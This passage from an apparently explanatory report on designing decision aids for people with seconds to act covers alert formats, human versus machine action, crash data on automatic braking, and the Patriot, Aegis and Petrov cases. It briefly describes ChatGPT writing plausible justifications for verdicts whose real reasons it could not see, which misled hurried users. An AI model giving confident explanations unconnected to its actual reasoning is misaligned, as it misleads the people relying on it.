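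If pilots or emergency doctors work the same way, they would not have compared alternatives in their last five seconds even without advice. Good advice then replaces little deliberation and mostly confirms what they were about to do. The interviews are limited evidence for this, because people may not remember, or even notice, alternatives they considered briefly. Recognition can also fail when an unusual problem looks like a common one.

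Wrong advice can do harm even if good advice replaces little thinking. The accumulation model can represent quick recognition as a high drift. Suppose an expert has a drift of 3 and boundaries 1 apart, and advice again shifts the start by 0.3. (The formula still works if *x₀* and *z* are both multiplied by 3.) The expert errs 5% of the time without advice, less than 1% with correct advice and 30% with wrong advice. The aid has to be right about 86% of the time to reduce the expert's errors overall, compared with 65% for the hurried person in the earlier example. Experts who are sure of what they see may give the advice less weight, which would reduce the harm.

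### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The existing experiments cannot settle the question, partly because their participants did not have years of experience. Rastogi's had practised on 15 students, and Loft's were mostly young adults with 40 training trials. The slow correct answers in Loft's task do suggest that people who resisted wrong advice kept examining the aircraft, while those who accepted it may have stopped early.

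Faster decisions alone do not show that advice has cut useful thinking short. In the first alien-puzzle experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people without a timer were faster and scored higher when the advice came with the puzzle than when they worked alone. They took 48 seconds instead of 63, and their average score was 0.74 instead of 0.58.

A better test would track the eyes of experienced operators who have a few seconds to act, some with advice and some without. If advice anchors them, those who get wrong advice should stop looking sooner than those who get none and miss information that would have corrected them, and a few extra seconds should reduce their errors. If operators instead choose by recognizing a familiar situation, both groups should check the same few cues and settle on an action equally early, and extra time should make little difference.

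The test would need both routine and unfamiliar situations, because the same expert might recognise the routine ones but rely on the advice in the unfamiliar ones. Averaging the results could hide overreliance in the unfamiliar situations, which the aid's designers may not have foreseen either.

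## Choosing what the aid says and shows

Wrong advice can lead a hurried person to take the wrong action, so designers have to decide how much advice an aid should give and in what form. The aid can sound a tone, name the hazard, recommend an action or explain the recommendation. Each added detail may save the person some thinking, but it also takes time to hear or read.

### Alert or advisory

An advisory saves the time a person would spend choosing a response, so it helps most when there are several possible responses and the best one isn't obvious. A driver who can only brake gains little from being told to brake. But an advisory can be wrong about the remedy as well as the danger.

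Experiments rarely separate the value of the instruction from the value of the alert. In NASA's early simulator study, Chappell and colleagues compared twelve airline crews who had TCAS with four who did not. The crews without it came within 1,000 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of another aircraft four times in 32 flights, while the crews with it never did in 96 flights. But TCAS detected the traffic as well as telling crews how to avoid it, and the crews without it never saw nine of the 33 aircraft that would have triggered a resolution advisory.

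The study also shows how people can misread an advisory that requires no action. Some resolution advisories only marked the climb or descent rates to avoid, and the crew could safely carry on as they were. These advisories came with a light and a tone but no spoken words. In 9 of 19 cases the pilots changed altitude anyway, by an average of 206 feet. The changes ranged from 3 to 854 feet, and 1,000 feet may be all that separates two aircraft near a busy airport. The aid should probably say when no change is needed.

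### One level or several

A likelihood alarm has more than one level of alert, such as amber for "possible danger" and red for "probable danger". In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested these alarms with people who had to keep a target on track while judging sets of numbers. They concluded that the alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks and do not necessarily add to the load.

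Later results are mixed. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk found the clearest benefit, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*. In their experiment, 44 students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing sums to order supplies while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. After each alert, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, with no other information. All the systems gave 68 alerts per 100 containers, about 29 of them true. The last two columns of the table are estimates from the average response rates, assuming that people could not tell true from false alerts of the same level.

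| Alert levels | Alerts answered | Faulty containers repaired | Good containers repaired needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 38 | 16 | 22 |
| Two | 28 | 17 | 11 |
| Three | 29 | 20 | 9 |

Both graded systems significantly reduced needless repairs, but neither significantly reduced how many faulty containers people let through. The students answered every top-level alert. With two levels, they ignored about three-quarters of the lower-level alerts, which included half of the true ones. The cry-wolf effect remained, but grading had shifted it to the alerts least likely to be true.

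With three levels, the students answered 12 of the 18 middle alerts and only 1 of the 34 lowest. Wiczorek and colleagues suspect that they were treating the lowest level as no alert, which would make the system a simple alarm with a stricter threshold. Such an alarm would sound 34 times, and about 23 of those alerts would be true. If people answered every alarm, they would repair more faulty containers than with any of the three systems tested, even though the alarm itself would miss more. A designer considering a graded alert should therefore also test a simple alarm with a stricter threshold.

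In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from grading alerts. In each of two experiments, 12 student pilots used a joystick to control a drifting cursor while watching a traffic display for conflicts. The graded alert had a "maybe" level for near misses and other close calls. In the first experiment, pilots using the graded alert responded faster when the cursor was easy to control but slower when it was hard, and their control of the cursor was about 7% worse overall.

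A difference between the two tasks may explain the conflict. The students in the chemical plant could not check an alert, so they could judge it only by its level. The pilots could look at the traffic, and typically took about nine seconds to respond. When people can check the situation themselves, a graded alert may be one more thing to interpret. A driver who can look up at the road is more like the pilots than the students.

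### Sound, sight or touch

Sound reaches people wherever they are looking, and drivers took over from automation faster after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual request. The advantage of sound was smaller in Wickens and Colcombe's study, where the visual alert lit up the whole border of the traffic display and was easy to see while doing the main task. In their first experiment, pilots responded no faster with sound but were much better at telling conflicts from safe encounters (a d′ of 2.14, against 1.37 with the visual alert).

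The second experiment had a lower threshold and therefore more false alarms. Pilots took 8.9 seconds with sound and 9.5 with the visual alert, and controlled the cursor about 5% less accurately with sound. Both differences were only marginally significant. They suggest that sound pulls attention away from other work, which helps in an emergency but disrupts that work if the aid sounds often.

Speech can carry an instruction, but the listener has to wait for the words. Stanton and Baber, in *Comparing Verbal Media for Alarm Handling*, found that people responded more slowly to spoken alarms than to text, but handled the fault about as well. This is a reason to keep spoken messages very short, though text is not necessarily better for someone who is looking elsewhere. At 150 words a minute, a 12-word sentence lasts nearly five seconds, about as long as a pilot has to start responding to a resolution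 advisory.

According to *Cognitive Response Efficiency Under Varying Audiovisual Display Modalities of Flight Deck Warnings* (2025), pilots receive most warnings by sight and sound and only a small share by vibration. A vibration can't easily carry much detail, but it may suit a noisy place or an alert with a single practised response.

### More traffic information, but no faster response

The NASA experiment directly tested whether supporting information saves time. All twelve TCAS crews had the same lights, sounds, spoken commands and vertical speed dial, which showed the rates to avoid. Four crews had no map of the traffic, four had one that appeared only during conflicts, and four had one that was always displayed.

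The amount of traffic information made no significant difference to response times. Pilots began to respond an average of 1.9 seconds after an advisory that required a manoeuvre, and only one of 57 responses took longer than five seconds. But with about 19 responses per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than a second. Every group had also received a light and tone well before the advisory, so these times are for pilots who were already expecting trouble.

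The map did make the manoeuvres smoother. Crews without one briefly exceeded the commanded climb or descent rate by an average of 2,272 feet per minute, compared with 1,221 for those with the conflict map and 1,317 for those with the continuous map. The total change in altitude did not differ significantly.

The map also had a drawback. Seven of the eight crews who had one used it to start avoiding traffic before TCAS issued an avoidance command, against their instructions. They did this 14 times in all. Designers who add a display have to assume that people will act on it, even when instructed not to.

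Pilots' opinions were a poor guide to the map's value. Crews with the continuous map rated TCAS 9.25 on a 10-point scale for helping them spot other aircraft, and crews without a map rated it 4.3, but every group spotted a little over half of the traffic.

### When the advice does not match the picture

Pilots responded more slowly to TCAS instructions to climb or descend through the other aircraft's altitude. Such an instruction can be correct if the other aircraft is climbing or descending fast, but following it looks like flying towards the danger. In these cases, crews without a map responded fastest and those with the conflict map slowest, possibly because the map gave pilots a reason to doubt the instruction. The average times still stayed within the limit.

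Pritchett and Hansman (1997), in *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, studied this doubt for aircraft landing side by side on closely spaced runways, where each pilot has to react quickly if the other aircraft strays. In their earlier simulator experiments, a modified TCAS reduced the number of times the aircraft came too close. But pilots did not follow its commands in 40% of the approaches, and the aircraft came too close more often in those.

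The pilots seemed to judge danger by whether the other aircraft had entered the strip between the two approach paths. An alerting system can do better by predicting where the aircraft will go. It may then sound while the strip is still empty, when a pilot who judges this way sees nothing wrong.

In a follow-up experiment, twelve people watched a traffic map and indicated when the other aircraft was straying towards them. They got alerts based on the strip rule in some runs, alerts based on a better rule developed at MIT in others, and no alerts in the rest. The map showed the strip, the boundary used by the MIT rule, or neither. Without alerts, showing a rule's strip or boundary on the map moved people's reactions closer to the time when that rule would have triggered an alert. With MIT alerts, people reacted closest in time to the alert when the map showed the MIT boundary and furthest from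 it when the map showed the strip, but this pattern was not statistically significant.

The results suggest, but do not prove, that people follow advice more readily when its logic matches what they can see. None of the participants were airline pilots, and they were told to use their own judgement. Showing the MIT boundary, too, brought reactions closer to the strip alerts, which does not fit the idea well. Perhaps any visible boundary helps people see why an alert has sounded.

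Pritchett and Hansman write that people may check a command before obeying it because they fear the system has failed, trust their own judgement more, or have information the system lacks. In a survey they cite, pilots said they had chosen not to follow 24.7% of TCAS commands, sometimes because they could see the other aircraft or had heard on the radio what it was going to do. Checking takes time even when the person then complies, as it probably did in Dixon's gauge experiment.

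A matching display can shorten the check, but only if people can understand the aid's rule at a glance. If the display and the aid use the same faulty data, such as readings from a broken sensor, the display will confirm the wrong advice. The alternative is to require people to obey the aid, as aviation law now does for TCAS, but this loses the benefit of their judgement when they know better.

### Explaining the advice

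Researchers call an aid transparent when it shows how it arrived at its advice. Tatasciore and Loft tested whether transparency could offset time pressure in their uninhabited-vehicle task, where people had 12 or 25 seconds to decide. Greater transparency made people better overall at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, but it did not reduce the harm done by the shorter limit. The benefit may not carry over to decisions made in five seconds.

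The evidence on whether transparency slows people's responses is inconsistent. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* reports better performance without slower responses, but contrasts this with previous research in which people took longer to respond.

Extra information does not always help. In another uninhabited-vehicle task, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) found no such improvement from telling people how confident the aid was. In Rastogi's experiment, by contrast, people corrected more of the AI's mistakes when they learned that its confidence was low. Letting people choose how much information to see does not seem to help either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people were no more accurate when they could choose than when the setting was fixed.

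Written explanations are riskier when people are in a hurry. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants answered, saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong half the time, and answered again. One group saw no explanation, another saw the words that had influenced the verdict, and a third read a short justification written by ChatGPT.

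Everyone in the experiment earned a bonus for correct answers. In one condition people also lost money for wrong answers, and in another they got the bonus only if they answered within 30 seconds. The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer, with no clear gain in accuracy.

The time limit did more harm, especially to people who read the written justifications. The justifications had helped readers accept correct verdicts and resist wrong ones when there was no added pressure, but readers became significantly worse at both under the time limit. People under the limit took an average of only 20 seconds, so they were not strictly short of time.

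ChatGPT had no access to the reasons behind the verdict and could write a justification for either answer, so a fluent explanation didn't indicate that the verdict was right. A person with time to reread the review might notice this, but someone in a hurry is less likely to. An aid used when there are only seconds to act should therefore save its reasons for training or for a review after the event.

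### Alerts for things people already know

A correct alert can still be a nuisance if the person has already noticed the problem. Designers can remove some of these alerts by grouping alarms that always occur together, or by delaying an alarm in case the reading returns to normal. A delay leaves less time to act, so it suits a slow industrial process better than a car.

Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2025), in *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms*, tried to detect what the person already knew. They had 24 engineering students watch a set of readings for alarms while keeping the water in a tank at the right level. The system replaced an alarm's chime and bright highlight with a silent outline if the reading's behaviour had made an alarm likely and the student had looked at the reading at least twice between four seconds and one second before the alarm.

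The students preferred this to ordinary alarms, but it did not significantly improve their control of the tank. Their gaze was also an unreliable sign of what they knew. The odds that a student had correctly predicted an alarm were nearly four times as high for muted alarms as for others, yet students often failed to predict the muted ones. The system muted the most alarms when readings fluctuated, but students' predictions were not best then. Herdt and colleagues suggest that repeated looks can be a sign of uncertainty as well as awareness.

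When there are only seconds to act, muting an alert because someone has looked at the hazard may remove their last prompt to act if they have not understood it. A needless chime is only a brief annoyance. Until gaze is a better guide to whether someone has understood a hazard, it is safer to soften the alert than to silence it, and to restore the full alert if the person does not respond.

### Matching the form to the time available

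The table gives starting points for a design, which its intended users would still need to test.

| Person's time budget | Form to try first | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | Sound or vibration with one practised response | Inference |
| 2 to 5 seconds, several possible actions | Early alert, then a spoken advisory of one or two words with the required action on a display | Simulator test by Chappell and colleagues; the limit on words is inference |
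| About 5 seconds, no means of checking | Graded alert, or a single alert with a stricter threshold | Laboratory test of grading by Wiczorek and colleagues; the stricter threshold is inference |
| About 10 seconds, with another demanding task | Single-level alert with sound | Laboratory test by Wickens and Colcombe |
| 12 to 25 seconds | Advisory with a display of how the aid reached it | Laboratory test by Tatasciore and Loft |
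| 30 seconds or more | Written reasons, if they are the aid's real ones | Inference |

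## Deciding whether the person or the machine acts

When people have less than two seconds to act, some will respond too late to even the clearest alert. The designer can let the machine act instead, but then it will act wrongly when there is a false alarm.

### What happens if nobody responds

A machine can advise a person, act only with the person's approval, act unless the person vetoes the action, or act alone. These arrangements differ mainly in what happens when the person does nothing.

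| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | When to consider it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | No action | The person has time to judge and act, and knows things the machine does not | TCAS resolution advisory flown by hand |
| Act on approval | No action | The person has time to judge, and a wrong action is much worse than none | Air-defence missile that needs an operator's consent |
| Act unless vetoed | Action | The machine is usually right, and the person can recognise some of its errors in time | Smartwatch that calls for help after a fall |
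| Act alone | Action | The person is too slow or may be incapacitated, and a wrong action is tolerable | Automatic emergency braking |

In an invented example, a machine proposes 1,000 actions, 900 of them right. The person can judge half of the proposals in time and, of those, stops 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. If the person must also carry out the action, only 40% of the proposals leave enough time for both.

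| Arrangement | Right actions taken | Wrong actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | 324 | 16 |
| Act on approval | 405 | 20 |
| Act unless vetoed | 855 | 70 |
| Act alone | 900 | 100 |

Replacing approval with a veto adds 450 right actions and 50 wrong ones, so approval is better only if a wrong action is more than nine times as bad as missing a right one. That threshold comes from the nine-to-one odds that a proposal is right, so the choice between approval and a veto does not depend on the person's speed or skill.

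Skill does matter in the choice between a veto and a machine that acts alone. Let *s* be the share of wrong proposals that a person with enough time stops, and *t* the share of right ones. The veto is worth having if

*cost of a wrong action / cost of a missed one > (odds that a proposal is right) × t/s*

In the example, the right-hand side is 9 × 0.1/0.6, or 1.5. The formula leaves out time, which limits what a veto can achieve. If hardly anyone can judge a proposal in time, a machine that acts unless vetoed behaves almost like one that acts alone, and a machine that needs approval hardly ever acts. The formula also does not include the harm from delaying right actions to allow time for a veto.

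A machine usually needs stronger evidence to act than to alert. In the earlier example, the threshold rule justified an alert at a 1% probability of danger. If a crash is only four times as bad as needless hard braking, then under the same rule the car should not brake until the probability reaches 20%, so it can reasonably warn first and brake later.

### Warning drivers or braking for them

In the earlier example of a car 90 metres from an obstacle, a system that reacted in 0.3 seconds stopped the car in time, while a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react crashed. Crash records show a similar advantage for automatic braking. In cars and light trucks from model years 2015 to 2020, forward collision warning alone reduced front-to-rear crashes by 16%, and warning combined with automatic braking reduced them by 49%. For crashes with injuries, the reductions were 19% and 53%.

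These estimates come from Aukema, Berman and colleagues, in *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, who matched equipment records for 47 million vehicles with police reports from 13 US states. The team had no reliable mileage figures, so it used crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind as a measure of exposure to traffic:

*effectiveness = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, with the feature) / (striking ÷ struck, without it)*

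If cars without the feature hit other vehicles 100 times for every 100 times they are hit, and cars with it do so 51 times, the feature is 49% effective. A logistic regression also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age and the weather. The method assumes the feature does not change how often other vehicles hit the car from behind. Sudden automatic braking could cause more of these crashes, which would make the feature look more effective than it is.

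If the groups of cars are otherwise comparable, automatic braking prevented about 39% of the crashes that the warning had failed to prevent (1 − 51/84). An earlier estimate from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, showed a larger effect from the warning. *Latest Study Confirms Value of Automatic Braking Systems* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2018) reports that the institute found reductions of 27% with the warning alone and 50% with the warning and automatic braking together.

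Newer data cover automatic braking but not warnings alone. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), from a partnership of carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, estimates that automatic braking cuts front-to-rear crashes by 49.1%, and those with moderate or worse injuries by 55.3%. The reduction in all front-to-rear crashes grew from 44% to 53% with newer generations of the technology. The University of Michigan's transport research institute (UMTRI, 2026) found that General Motors vehicles with automatic braking, from model years 2020 to 2024, had 57% fewer injury crashes in which they struck another vehicle from behind. PARTS no longer analyses cars that only warn, because few newer models do, so the best direct comparison involves older warnings. A better warning might achieve more than the 16% reduction.

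Steering shows a similar pattern, with smaller effects. Lane departure warning alone had no significant effect on crashes in which a single car left the road. Cars that also steered back into the lane had 5.3% fewer of these crashes. But some warnings work without automatic action. UMTRI credits General Motors' lane-change alert with a 13% reduction in lane-change crashes.

In large trucks, automatic braking has shown no advantage over warnings alone. AASHTO Journal's *IIHS* describes a comparison of about 2,000 crashes at 62 trucking companies between 2017 and 2019. Trucks with only a warning had 44% fewer rear-end crashes than trucks with neither technology, and trucks with automatic braking had 41% fewer. For crashes of all kinds, the reductions were 22% and 12%. Automatic braking systems generally include a warning, according to IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large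 trucks too*, so the braking itself seems to have added nothing. Professional drivers may respond better to warnings, or the trucks with each system may have differed in other ways. Designers should not assume that the advantage found in cars carries over to every vehicle.

Automatic braking also works less well in some situations. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) examined 495,253 crashes in which a car hit the vehicle ahead. Cars with automatic braking made up an unusually large share of those crashes on curves and wintry roads, and among older drivers. Equipped cars would make up a larger share of crashes on ice than on dry roads if the braking prevented fewer crashes on ice, so the larger share does not mean that the braking causes crashes. The records also do not include whether a system was switched on.

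### The US braking rule

Nearly all new cars sold in the United States already have automatic braking. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* announced on 2 December 2026 that 20 manufacturers had fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit it to at least 95% of their vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds. The pledge set a low standard, since a system could qualify by slowing the vehicle by 10 mph in either a 12 mph or a 25 mph test.

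The federal rule, FMVSS 127, is much stricter. It requires cars to avoid hitting other vehicles at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Large manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites, as one reason, the trouble model year 2025 cars had avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency has also asked for data on needless braking and the dangers of unexpected stops.

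The new deadline is still a proposal, with 60 days for public comment. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls it "an unnecessary delay" (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). A court challenge to the rule has been on hold since February 2025, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins. For now, a buyer cannot assume that "automatic emergency braking" on a specification sheet means the system works at motorway speed or at night.

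### The train warning that drivers cancelled by reflex

For decades, British railways have used a system that brakes a train unless the driver cancels the braking. The Automatic Warning System, which spread across the network from the 1950s, sounds a bell or chime in the cab as a train approaches a green signal and a horn as it approaches a yellow or red one. After the horn, the train brakes unless the driver presses a button within two or three seconds.

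This works well for a driver who has fallen asleep or collapsed. But on a busy line, a driver may pass many yellow signals in a row and correctly cancel the horn at each one. The horn is the same for a red signal, so the practised response to yellow also cancels the braking at red, even if the driver hasn't read the signal. In the formula's terms, drivers stopped nearly all of the machine's proposed actions, whether right or wrong.

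On 5 October 1999, a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and collided with an express, killing 31 people. The driver had cancelled the warning. Lord Cullen's public inquiry also found serious faults in the signal's placement and visibility, so cancelling the warning by reflex was at most part of the cause.

Regulations made two months earlier already required a second layer, the Train Protection and Warning System. It has transmitters on the track at many signals that protect junctions, and they trigger a train's brakes if it passes the signal at red. Another pair of transmitters, some distance before the signal, triggers the brakes early if the train covers the gap between them too quickly. The driver cannot cancel this braking in advance. The older horn and button remain in use, so drivers still get the early warning, but safety no longer depends entirely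 on how they respond.

Automatic braking suits railways because a stationary train is usually safe. But some drivers have reset the system after it stopped their train and driven on without the signaller's permission. Designers therefore also have to decide who can reset the system after it has acted.

### Pulling up when the pilot cannot

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a target or unconscious from the forces of a tight turn. Between 1992 and 2004, the US Air Force lost 34 F-16s and 24 lives in such crashes, according to DefenceTalk. Making warnings louder would not prevent the crashes in which the pilot is unconscious.

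The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. It waits until a pilot who intended to pull up would already have done so, then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. This delay makes needless interventions rare, because in ordinary low flying the pilot acts first. In an early rescue during a steep strafing attack, the system activated at "the very last possible second", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

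Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The manufacturer has an interest in that number, and nobody can prove what a pilot would otherwise have done, but some cases leave little doubt. Popular Science reports on two pilots who passed out over a Nevada training range. The system pulled up from about 2,600 feet in one case and 4,000 feet in the other, and both pilots came round in time to help with the recovery. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of these F-16 deaths, but this is a developer's estimate, and a count of rescues cannot confirm it.

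Pilots can override the system, as Defence Blog notes. That helps if the terrain data are wrong, but the design does not depend on anyone using the override. Automatic action makes sense for Auto GCAS because the pilot may have no usable time and a brief, needless climb usually does little harm. The US Air Force has extended it to the F-35, and Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the navy would start fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

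### Automatic TCAS manoeuvres

The evidence is less clear for airliners, where the pilot is conscious and may disagree with the machine. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) tested airline pilots in a simulator with a full version of TCAS. The pilots flew in a busy stream of arrivals at Dallas-Fort Worth under a controller's direction, and the researchers urged them to use their best judgement.

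Pilots fully complied with the resolution advisory in 68% of runs, but on average they were in compliance for 96.6% of the time an advisory lasted. These figures can both be true if most lapses were short. In the 32% of runs with a lapse, pilots were out of compliance for an average of about 11% of the advisory, or three seconds in 30. A few pilots may still have done the opposite of the TCAS instruction. The average also gives little indication of whether the lapses came at the start, when a delay does most harm.

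A training programme helped, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. When the aircraft flew the advisory automatically, the share of runs with full compliance rose. But in crossing climbs, where the aircraft has to climb through the other aircraft's altitude, automation greatly reduced the proportion of time in compliance. This may be because pilots took over when the aircraft seemed to be climbing into danger. Chappell's crews had also responded more slowly to crossing manoeuvres.

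Automatic execution therefore removes the delay in starting a manoeuvre, but a pilot who distrusts the manoeuvre can still interrupt it. An airline that buys Airbus's automatic option should train crews on crossing manoeuvres in particular. Without that training, pilots may interrupt these manoeuvres because the correct action looks wrong.

Airbus also lets the machine override the pilot. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) contrasts Airbus's "hard" limits, which stop pilots from making inputs that could damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control, with Boeing's "soft" limits, which warn pilots but let them continue. Both companies' airliners have good safety records, so neither approach is clearly safer in all situations. Kahn and colleagues put more weight on applying one approach consistently and telling pilots about any departure from it.

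### The case for a human veto

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flare of rocket engines.

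Petrov had information about American strategy, other sensors and the warning system itself that the system could not take into account. He told David Hoffman of The Washington Post in 1999 that he did not expect anyone to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Ground-based radar showed nothing, and he knew that the satellite system was new and unfinished. He could use this information without being better than the machine at detecting launches.

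The general argument for a veto is that designers cannot list every situation in advance. Someone on the spot may know that an exercise is under way, that a sensor has just come back from repair or that friendly aircraft are due. Machines with the same software also tend to make the same mistake in the same circumstances, while different people may not. When the action is irreversible and the machine could be wrong about something basic, a veto that works only occasionally can still be very valuable. By the formula, if a wrong action is a million times as bad as a short delay, even a poor judge of the machine's errors should have the right to stop the machine.

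Petrov's case supports this argument only under conditions like his. He took about five minutes to decide, whereas a pilot has about five seconds to start following a resolution advisory. He had radar as an independent source of evidence, and he understood the system. He was only reporting to the people who would make the decision, so his judgement was one check among several. He also thought that other officers might have acted differently. He told the BBC in 2013 that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders.

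### Patriot in 2003

Twenty years later, Patriot crews in Iraq had a veto in much less favourable conditions. Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. An operator must consent before it fires in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion it shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people.

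In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the losses to decisions made long before. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the 1970s and had warned of such problems in a 1992 working paper. He later led the army's study of how Patriot crews had performed. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit, whereas Patriot had to work in crowded skies. Patriot's rules were "brittle", meaning that they handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly, and the army's original guidance was not to use the automatic mode.

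That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles because the missiles arrived too quickly for an operator to manage each step. The army came away with great confidence in the system, and it then assigned less experienced crews to Patriot and gave them less training. That training emphasised drills, and crews learned to trust the machine's classifications.

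After the Tornado incident, commanders improvised a safeguard to give people time for a second look. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made them ready. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile on the radar. A tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode the system fired once the launchers were ready. There was no missile where the interceptor was heading, and it homed in on an F-18.

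An army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not stopped the interceptor in flight. Hawley regards this as hindsight. The director formally had a veto, but he either did not know which mode the launchers were in or forgot it under pressure. Hawley also doubts that the crew knew what they had hit. He calls an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

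Requiring approval would not have been enough either. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and an operator approved the attack on a misidentified target. The air force later required its own approval for every launch. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the restriction in effect took Patriot out of the war. Hawley considers it luck that no more missiles came.

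Hawley counts two friendly-fire shootdowns in 11 engagements, so the odds that an engagement was right were 4.5 to 1. If a wrong launch and a missed missile were equally bad, a veto would help only if crews were at least 4.5 times as likely to stop a wrong launch as a right one. Eleven engagements are too few for a precise figure, but the calculation shows why training matters. A longer veto window doesn't help a crew that cannot tell right launches from wrong ones, though even a skilled crew needs enough time to act.

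Hawley thinks automatic fire is necessary against a large salvo of missiles, which would overwhelm people. He objects to using it where the machine makes mistakes that only a skilled person could catch, and then not developing that skill in crews. The army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications, but he thinks it has not lengthened their training enough.

### How the navy uses Aegis

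The US Navy's Aegis system has modes much like Patriot's. It can identify an aircraft or missile and fire without a human command, although an operator can halt the engagement. Kahn and colleagues argue that the difference lies in how the two services use the systems. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help to identify a target, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 navy training manual warns that the equipment used to tell friend from enemy may be faulty.

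The comparison suggests that a service that invests in its people can preserve real human judgement when using a machine that can act alone. It does not show that the navy's approach produces fewer mistakes, because ships and land batteries face different threats and there are too few shootdowns to compare rates.

Aegis ships have also shot down the wrong aircraft. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian boats, reported it as military and descending. In December 2024 another Aegis ship, the USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy fighter. People with authority over a machine can reject its correct information as well as accept its mistakes, and stress makes both more likely.

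### Measuring how much the person contributes

An organisation can call an arrangement "human control" even if the person hardly affects the outcome. In *The Responsibility Quantification Model of Human Interaction With Automation* (2020), Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, the psychologist who separated compliance from reliance, proposed a way to measure how much the person affects the outcome.

Their measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For a choice between acting and not acting, entropy is 1 bit if the two are equally likely and 0 if the outcome is certain. The person's share of responsibility is

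*responsibility = H(action | machine) / H(action)*

*H(action)* is the uncertainty about the action for someone who doesn't know the machine's recommendation, and *H(action | machine)* is the uncertainty that remains for someone who does. If the recommendation always determines the action, no uncertainty remains and the person's responsibility is zero. If knowing the recommendation does not help to predict the action, the person's responsibility is 100%.

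The table shows the result when the machine recommends acting half the time and the person overrides both kinds of recommendation equally often.

| Recommendations overridden | Person's responsibility |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 20% | 72% |
| 50% | 100% |

"Responsibility" here means causal influence, not blame. A court could still hold a commander liable for an action even if the measure shows almost no human contribution. Comparing causal influence with liability helps identify jobs in which people are held accountable for outcomes they do little to determine.

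Douer and Meyer tested the model in *Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2021). People classified items with the help of systems of varying quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with how much people actually contributed and how responsible they felt. The exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better system. They overrode the system more than they should have, so they contributed more than the model's ideal user would and made worse decisions.

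A high score therefore doesn't show good control. In the table, the person who overrides half of the recommendations could be choosing at random. Someone who checks every recommendation carefully and finds them all correct scores zero, although that person might have caught a serious error the next day. The measure is also an average over many decisions, so a single intervention like Petrov's barely affects it.

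Anyone who approves a human veto over the machine should pair this measure with a record of which recommendations people override. In simulator trials with planted errors and real time limits, evaluators can record how often crews stop wrong actions and right ones. If crews stop both at about the same rate, their vetoes are little better than chance. If they stop almost nothing, even the planted errors, the machine is acting alone and needs to be safe enough to do so.

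## Preparing for an aid that is wrong, silent or contradicted

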